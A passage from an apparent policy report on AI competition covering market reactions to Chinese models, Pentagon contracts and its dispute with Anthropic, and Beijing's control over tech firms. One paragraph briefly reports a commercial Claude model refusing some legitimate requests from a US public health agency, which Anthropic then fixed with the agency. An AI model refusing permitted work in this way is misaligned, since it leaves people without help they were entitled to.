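| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

The American stock market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and after Kimi K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga argues that R1 was news about the cost of making AI. If a lab could build a leading model so cheaply, the world might need fewer chips, so chipmakers' shares fell the most. Kimi K3 had a much smaller price advantage. Running it on a standard set of tests cost 29% less than running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost four times as much as running Musk's Grok 4.5. Taboga therefore interprets K3 as news that another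 credible supplier had entered the market at existing prices.

On that reading, the companies most at risk were those that sold similar models and had little other business. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 replaced it. Alibaba also makes AI models, but it has a huge shopping business and its own cloud, and its shares barely moved. The biggest losers were Moonshot's Chinese competitors, though one would expect Chinese labs to have gained if investors had seen K3 mainly as a Chinese victory over America.

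This is useful evidence about what investors thought, but it has several weaknesses. Taboga notes that both periods fell in earnings season, and that in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and watching renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore treats the figures as descriptive, not as estimates of the models' effects. Gordon (2026) also reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that chip shares were already falling before K3 appeared. The futures for OpenAI and Anthropic traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders can move the price.

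The R1 period also covers only one day of trading, because a weekend fell in the middle, while the K3 period covers two. More importantly, neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was publicly traded in January 2025. If they had been, their shares might have collapsed after R1 too, so the apparent shift from chipmakers to Chinese labs is less certain than the table suggests.

Investors also care about profits, so they tend to treat any event as commercial, and their reaction can't show what Altman or Trump feared. They were also wrong about R1. The Nasdaq 100 recovered within days, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, the four leading American labs' closed models lost market share but processed nearly 40 times as much text in July 2026 as in January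 2025.

### How labs and Washington reacted to Kimi K3

American labs again released new models soon after K3. Taboga reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 within days, overtaking K3 on a leading index, and that Google also released new models. Some commentators think the labs keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, but no public evidence confirms this. As with OpenAI's response to Gemini 3, K3 could have affected only the timing of Claude Opus 5's launch.

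OpenAI and Anthropic also warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Amodei argued that a developer can't withdraw such a model or repair its safeguards after releasing it. This is a real safety problem, and it applies equally to American open models. But restrictions would also have removed cheaper competitors just as both companies were preparing to go public.

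Companies with different interests took the other side. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed a letter defending open-weight models on 24 July, and Google and OpenAI soon joined, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic didn't sign, although Amodei said three days later that it opposed a blanket ban and wanted controls based on what a model can do, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). A group of 179 start-ups, many of which used foreign models, also asked the White House not to block those models.

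David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued for light regulation twice in about a week. On 17 July he called Kimi K3 "concerning" and said of new restrictions on American AI, "This is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But a few days later, when officials were considering a ban on Chinese models, he wrote that "The Kimi Panic needs to stop", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). His view of the Chinese threat seems to have had little effect on the policy he recommended.

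The US government's accusations were much more specific than they had been after R1. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. He also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that Chinese companies aren't allowed to buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation accusation and argued that the practice is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

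K3's Chinese origin clearly mattered. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models in general while attacking Moonshot. The security case against K3 was less clear, because American and British government testers found it significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. An accusation of theft also has a commercial side. Anthropic would want to stop a Canadian company from copying Fable too, although it would probably sue first.

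The threats produced little action that summer. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that officials discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers, then backed off after the technology industry objected. Diplomatic concerns may also have held officials back. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that before K3 appeared, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration hadn't blacklisted any Chinese lab over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

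On 16 November, four months after K3, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. K3 probably strengthened the case for the rule, since Kratsios had accused Moonshot of accessing banned chips in Thailand. But ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House had also passed a bill to close the same gap, so the rule had at least three plausible causes.

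By then the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their own defences against distillation, which helped delay Zhipu's next large model, according to one source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These defences protect the labs' products from a competitor, so the companies would have wanted them even if the US and China were not rivals.

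### How Beijing reacted

Chinese officials embraced DeepSeek quickly. On the day R1 came out, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked for opinions on government policy. The invitation can't have been a response to R1, but DeepSeek's previous model had attracted attention in December. On 17 February Liang joined Jack Ma of Alibaba and other business leaders at a meeting with Xi Jinping. State-owned telecoms companies and several city governments began using DeepSeek's models that month.

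The Chinese government's support came with restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. The Information reported in March that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports and that officials were screening potential investors. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they describe a government protecting a valuable asset.

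There is little sign that Beijing made DeepSeek move faster. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed the release. If so, the state slowed its most famous lab to help a Chinese chipmaker. After K3, Xi called for more open-source AI and for using AI throughout industry. This continued existing policy and gave Chinese labs political support for a strategy that was already winning them customers.

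### What two events can separate

The labs' reactions to R1 look mostly commercial, since OpenAI's clearest changes gave users something DeepSeek already offered. This fits the race model, because with R1 a Chinese lab came unusually close to the quality of the best American models, at a far lower price.

The evidence doesn't show that Chinese rivals matter as much to American labs as domestic ones do. R1 and K3 caused unusual alarm, but the labs react to each other throughout the year. The evidence also can't rule out a sincere fear of China, which Altman's cheerful public messages wouldn't necessarily have revealed.

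American officials reacted to the models because they were Chinese, but their concern didn't consistently lead to policy. Companies that sold chips or used cheap models opposed restrictions, and the White House wanted a truce with Beijing. By 2026, commercial competition was also hard to separate from rivalry between states, because Anthropic and OpenAI were warning officials about competitors that the officials already distrusted.

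R1 and K3 are only two cases, and they aren't independent. By the time K3 appeared, investors had seen the market recover from R1, and officials had a year's worth of rejected proposals to revive. A better test would be an equally strong and cheap open model from an allied country such as France. If American labs hurried to match it and officials did nothing, that would be good evidence that labs respond to the competition and officials to which country the model comes from.

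## Are government contracts giving the United States a state channel of its own?

American officials did little about Chinese labs after R1 and Kimi K3, but over the same period they became customers of the American ones. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The money is trivial for most of the labs. But when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, officials tried to cut it off from every defence contractor, which threatened far more revenue than the agreement had offered.

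### How the labs came to work for the Pentagon

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google promised not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited use for "military and warfare" until January 2024. Google withdrew its promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for AI leadership in the blog post announcing the change, and argued that democracies should lead. By that summer, according to Fortune (2025), working with the Defense Department was no longer taboo in Silicon Valley.

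Anthropic got its models onto classified systems before its rivals. It did so through Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In early March 2026 the military was still not using Google's, OpenAI's or xAI's models on those systems.

OpenAI won the first of the four agreements in June 2025. The next month, the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI (Breaking Defense, 2025). Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat, and the prototypes became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

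The labs' military work has grown since then. OpenAI announced another deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. On 31 August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### What the contracts are worth

Each of the 2025 agreements allows up to $200 million in payments but doesn't guarantee that amount. The labs have to compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, it committed $1,999,998, or about 1% of the maximum.

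Federal spending on AI as a whole has a similar gap between committed and potential value. Brookings finds that the money agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, while the contracts' potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The 2026 commitments were only about 8% of the potential total, and much of that money goes to companies that don't build frontier models.

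Suppose, generously, that each lab received its whole $200 million in a single year:

| Lab | Annual revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | $0.43 billion (third quarter of 2025 × 4) | 47% |
| OpenAI | $13 billion (2025) | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | $67.2 billion (third quarter of 2026 × 4) | 0.3% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | About $400 billion (2025) | 0.05% |

The years don't match, which matters because the labs have grown so quickly. Anthropic's revenue was running at just over $5 billion a year in August 2025, so the $200 million ceiling was then about 4% of its sales. The ceiling was much larger relative to xAI's revenue, which was reportedly only $107 million in the third quarter of 2025. But xAI also reportedly lost $1.46 billion that quarter, so even the full $200 million would have covered less than two weeks of losses.

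The four ceilings add up to $800 million. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about $2.3 billion a day, or $800 million in less than nine hours.

### Why a small customer can have a lot of influence

A lab needs government approval before it can sell to the most sensitive customers. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 it also received federal security approval to handle the most sensitive unclassified data. These approvals give a lab a head start over competitors that lack them, which it would lose if the government withdrew them.

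The labs seem to value access to the government more than immediate revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. Companies often give products away to win customers who will later pay full price, so these offers are also ordinary commercial behaviour.

The government's greatest influence comes from its power to exclude a company. Many of the labs' business customers also sell to the Pentagon. If officials order those customers to stop using a lab's models, the lab can lose sales unrelated to defence.

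### The limits Anthropic wanted

Anthropic's contracts for national security work already allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

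Dario Amodei supported the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for them, given how grave a mistake could be. On the surveillance limit, he argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still be dangerous. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

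Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts. In it, he also called for the military to have new models within 30 days of public release and argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend). This is the clearest example of an American official asking for more speed and less caution.

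On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its contractors or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

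Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The military was reportedly using Claude in its war with Iran at the time.

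The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still negotiating and told Amodei by email, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic was trying to persuade a court, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage, but the government didn't rebut the estimate.

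### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and that they hadn't given it a fair chance to respond.

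Lin also found that Anthropic didn't fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers sabotage by an adversary. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon installed it. The government was also still discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

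The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington hears challenges under this law, and in April it refused to suspend the designation made under it. It called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company, compared with interfering in military purchases during a war. On 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

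On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition. Because the two rulings concern different laws, Lin's earlier one still protected Anthropic from the wider ban, but the company remained shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

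On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

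The Pentagon had some legitimate concerns. It had come to depend on a single company for a technology it was using in a war, and its lawyer told the appeals court that Anthropic might add new limits later, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Thayer similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vital supplier shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. I think these are good reasons to buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer suggested, but poor reasons to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to defence.

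### What the other labs did

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. Sam Altman said that the deal included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that he had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Within days, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement, and the company amended the agreement to strengthen its language on surveillance. OpenAI hurried a sensitive agreement just as a competitor lost its place with the Pentagon, but the amendments suggest that criticism from staff and the public also influenced the company.

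Michael, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), said that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude. He also said that users of Maven, now a Palantir system, much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael was defending his own decision during a lawsuit, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence of their quality, but the Pentagon clearly found replacements within months.

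Some employees of the rival labs OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic, and several technology trade groups also asked the appeals court to hear their concerns, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The trade groups worried that their members could be the next to lose business over a disagreement with the government.

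Hegseth had told Amodei at their February meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If every frontier lab had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to force a company to cooperate. Competition between labs therefore gave the state much of its influence. That competition also makes it harder to classify the pressure as commercial or state-directed. A defence ministry would probably object to a supplier's limits even if China had no AI industry, but Anthropic's refusal hurt the company because American competitors could take its place.

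The Pentagon's requirements can also affect how a model behaves. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Fewer refusals don't necessarily make a model less safe. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A military planner may similarly need answers that a developer wouldn't give the public. But the same change could also remove refusals that would have prevented a serious mistake.

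### Land, chips and laboratories

The government also helps companies build AI infrastructure. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for this purpose, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. That November, it lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. Companies still pay for most of the construction, but a permit or a power connection can be worth more to them than a grant if it saves a year of waiting.

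The government has also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid for mostly with grants Intel had won but not yet received. That is 11 times the combined ceiling of the four labs' contracts, but Intel isn't a leading supplier of the chips that train frontier models, so the investment does more for American manufacturing than for the current race. The proposed 5% stake in OpenAI would connect the government to a frontier lab much more directly.

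The national laboratories offer AI companies scientific data, supercomputers and expert users. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Later that year, the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. These partnerships can help with safety as well as speed, because government scientists have knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons that the companies need to test their models properly.

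Some other democracies directly support companies that build AI models. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams for a programme worth about 530 billion won ($380 million), with regular evaluations that eliminate the weakest. In January 2026 it dropped two of them, including one led by the internet company Naver, which had used part of a model from China's Alibaba. By eliminating teams on a fixed schedule, the government is deliberately creating race pressure, although these teams are trying to catch up with the frontier. France has relied more on investment and purchasing. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral, the country's leading AI company, and the armed forces ministry has a framework agreement to use its models. But the largest investor in Mistral's September 2025 funding round was a private company, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Both governments want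 to depend less on foreign AI, so they are responding to competition from American companies as well as Chinese ones.

### Is the state driving the race or buying from it?

There is little sign so far that the American state's money or orders are changing how quickly the labs develop new models, as one would expect if the state were driving the race. The labs built their models mainly for other customers, and the Pentagon often lags behind those customers. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil didn't let users build agents.

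Anthropic also kept growing after the Pentagon turned against it, and investors still bought its shares in November. But Lin's orders blocked the most damaging sanctions for most of the year, so this doesn't prove the government's threats are harmless. Without the orders, Anthropic might have lost enough customers to fall behind or give in.

The argument that the state is becoming a driver of race pressure depends more on what happens in the future. If agencies eventually spent the full $91.8 billion and frontier labs received a large share, the government would become one of their biggest customers. Labs might then schedule releases around military deadlines. Federal land and electricity could matter sooner, since a lab that can't power its chips has to slow down however much money it has.

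For now, the US government looks like a small customer in a commercial race, though it has unusual power over how labs limit the use of their models. In China, too, the state seems to influence how AI is used more than the pace of research. But Anthropic could challenge its government in court and partly win, which would be much harder for a Chinese company.

The Pentagon now wants several suppliers because, as Michael put it, the leading company may change every month. Having several makes the military less dependent on any one lab and each lab easier to replace. A lab that wants to keep its limits on how the military uses its model has more bargaining power if that model is far ahead, so even a cautious developer has another reason to hurry.

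## Could Beijing hold back its AI companies if it chose to?

Beijing could almost certainly stop an AI company from doing a particular thing. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese officials halted the world's largest share sale, fined Alibaba a record amount, pressured ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York Stock Exchange and closed most of the private tutoring industry. Chinese companies can in theory challenge such decisions in court, as Anthropic did in the United States, but few do. It is much less clear that China's leaders would want to slow AI down, or that they could slow a whole industry as easily as they discipline one company.

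### The crackdown on internet companies

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, planned to raise about $34 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Much of its profit came from arranging consumer loans with banks' money, so the banks carried most of the risk. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded both companies, publicly criticised China's financial regulation. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) explains that regulators had been drafting tighter rules since 2018 but took the matter to the top leadership only after his criticism. On 31 October a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He decided that all financial businesses should face the same regulation. Two days later, four regulators summoned Ma and proposed that online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

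The competition regulator next investigated Alibaba for making merchants choose between its shopping sites and those of competitors, a practice its rival JD.com had accused it of in 2015. The regulator opened the investigation on 24 December 2020, finished it in less than four months, and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of the company's 2019 sales in China. Alibaba responded by thanking the regulator. Officials then summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct similar conduct.

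DiDi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, although the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had reportedly urged it to check its data security first. Two days later the CAC announced an investigation, and it soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. DiDi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) the following month.

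In July 2021 the Party and the State Council ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profits and barred them from raising money on the stock market. The Education Ministry later reported that the number of physical tutoring centres for these subjects had fallen from about 124,000 to fewer than 5,000 by the autumn of 2022. Some tutors carried on illegally, so the real fall was probably smaller. In August 2021 the gaming regulator restricted children under 18 to playing online games for one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

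| Action | Agency | Legal basis | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to Ant's share sale | Shanghai Stock Exchange, after four financial regulators met Ma | Listing rules on major changes in a company's regulation | 10 days after Ma's speech |
| Alibaba's fine | State Administration for Market Regulation | Anti-Monopoly Law | Less than four months |
| DiDi investigation | CAC | National Security Law and Cybersecurity Law | Began two days after the listing and took about a year |
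| Tutoring ban | General offices of the Party and the State Council | Policy directive, not a statute | About five months for companies to convert |
| Gaming limits | National Press and Publication Administration | Agency notice tightening one from 2019 | Two days |

The crackdown eased as the economy weakened. In March 2022 Liu He's committee promised to support internet companies and end the campaign. Singer and Sheehan report that economic growth fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and that youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan, which many investors took as the end of the crackdown. The government could punish its most successful companies while growth was strong, but it seems to have found this much harder in a slump.

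### What the crackdown cost

Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, according to the interviewer in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, a conversation with Zhang. China's lockdowns and property slump contributed to the loss along with the crackdown, as did rising American interest rates, which hurt technology shares everywhere. But Zhang argues that the state's power over companies made these losses worse. Investors knew that a Chinese company could do little to resist its government, so any hint of official displeasure could make its shares plummet.

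The effect on venture investment is harder to isolate. As well as the fall in foreign participation since 2018, Wang reports that funds denominated in dollars went from nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. State capital filled much of the gap. At least three policies contributed to this change:

- *China's 2018 finance rules.* These restricted the wealth-management products that had supplied most domestic private money. They came two years before the crackdown and mainly affected Chinese savers, so they don't explain why foreigners left.
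- *The crackdown itself.* It made consumer internet companies look risky to all investors, and DiDi's experience made a foreign listing look dangerous.
- *American measures.* A law on auditing threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. In August 2023 President Biden also ordered restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. They took effect only in January 2025, but many investors left early.

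The kinds of companies that lost funding give some indication of the crackdown's own effect. Zhang says much less money went into consumer technology and investors turned to "hard tech" such as chips. Biden's order would have pushed money the other way, because it covered chips and AI but not shopping apps, and the finance rules affected every industry. The crackdown therefore probably caused the fall in consumer technology funding, while Washington probably also contributed a lot to the near-disappearance of dollar funds after 2021. These figures aren't enough to separate the effects more precisely.

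The crackdown may even have helped AI development. It discouraged investors from backing new consumer apps, such as food delivery, and left new companies more dependent on state money, which officials could direct toward the technologies they wanted. Zhang thinks it also gave the government more leverage to push the big internet companies toward advanced research that would help China compete with the United States.

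### Why regulation swings from lax to harsh

The crackdown mainly targeted financial risk, control of data and market power. AI had been a national priority since 2017, and officials kept promoting it throughout. So the episode is strong evidence that Beijing can restrain companies but weak evidence that it would restrain AI. Zhang's account of Chinese regulation gives a better idea of when it might.

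According to Zhang, China's top leaders hold enormous power but know little about any particular industry. They rely on regulators, whose careers depend on pleasing them. When the leaders want growth, regulators avoid confronting successful companies and are slow to report problems. The companies lobby for favourable treatment and look for gaps between agencies. Ant, for example, described itself as a technology company to avoid being regulated like a bank. Censorship also keeps public complaints quiet. The problems therefore grow until they threaten a crisis, and then the leaders step in.

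At that point the regulators' incentives reverse. Acting harshly now shows loyalty and wins their agency more power, and courts rarely stop them from going too far. This explains why regulators opened no formal investigation into JD.com's complaint about Alibaba for five years, then imposed a record fine in four months.

Zhang sees the same pattern in AI. In the 2024 interview, she warned that a lax approach to AI "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), she noted that the new five-year plan endorses "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let a technology develop and intervene quickly once it causes a concrete problem. Zhang thinks that China's internet economy benefited from such tolerance in its early years and that generative AI is now receiving similar treatment.

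If she is right, Beijing would probably restrain AI suddenly, after a visible accident, and perhaps too harshly. That could work reasonably well for fraud or a data leak, because regulators can punish the company and compensate the victims. It would be a poor defence against an irreversible catastrophe, because the catastrophe might be the accident that triggers the regulation.

Singer and Sheehan instead explain the timing by the Party's confidence in China's technology. During the crackdown, many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. ChatGPT ended that confidence in late 2022, just as the economy was slowing. On this view, a Chinese lead in AI would make Beijing more willing to restrain its companies, and American attempts to keep China behind would make it less willing. DeepSeek's success in 2025 restored some of the confidence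 that favors restraint, but weak growth still discourages it.

The two explanations are compatible, since leaders could act on a serious accident more easily if they also felt secure. Both suggest that restraint is unlikely while China is behind, lacks growth and has had no major accidents.

### Approval before a chatbot's release

China already requires companies to get approval for many AI products before releasing them. This approval system grew out of rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022 and required some companies to register their algorithms with the CAC. In April 2023 the CAC proposed much stricter rules for generative AI. Singer and Sheehan describe one requirement, that all training data and outputs be true and accurate, as effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars publicly criticised the draft, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly against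 it. The CAC published a softer version in July.

Under the final rules, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A technical standard from February 2024 indicates what the assessment involves. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. Answers can be unacceptable because of discrimination or privacy violations as well as political content.

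These rules held back Baidu's Ernie chatbot. Baidu introduced it in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after the authorities had approved it. By then ChatGPT had been available elsewhere for nine months. Approvals later became much more common. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, bringing the total to 302, so registration doesn't seem to have stopped Chinese companies from competing intensely.

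The rules do much less to slow the development of more powerful models, because they exempt companies that build AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A lab could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. Still, the CAC now has staff who know the companies and have experience testing their models. If the leadership became worried about catastrophic risks, it could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the existing system, which would be quicker than building a new one.

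### The forced unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus

In 2026 the Chinese government intervened directly, ordering the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. Manus's Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut back its staff in China. Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

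On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that in March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* notes that the one-sentence announcement gave no detailed reasons.

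The NDRC acted under a system, dating from 2021, for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment. A review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that he thinks the Manus decision was probably the first publicly reported use of the system to prohibit a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company. He suggests that officials objected to losing technology, data and skilled staff to a major American company. They also seem to have treated Manus as Chinese wherever its headquarters were, because its founders had built it in China.

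Meta accepted the order. The founders' presence in China gave the government leverage it would not have had over a company based entirely abroad. Meta also had a good reason to avoid a fight, because it earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, even though its apps don't operate in China. In June, Manus's original backers, including Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By early September, Manus was operating independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

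The Manus case is the best evidence that Beijing can control an AI company even after it has moved abroad. But the order didn't restrict what Manus could build or how quickly. If Zhou is right about the motive, officials were trying to help China compete with the United States, and they kept one more company in an already crowded Chinese market.

The order may eventually discourage private investment. Founders and investors often make their money by selling a start-up to a larger company, and American technology companies are among the richest buyers. Days before the order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering requiring leading technology companies to get approval before accepting American money. A spokesman for the NDRC later denied that it had ever told companies to refuse foreign investment, according to Deng in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*. Investors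 may still worry about the next deal, whatever the official policy is.

### The campaign against involution

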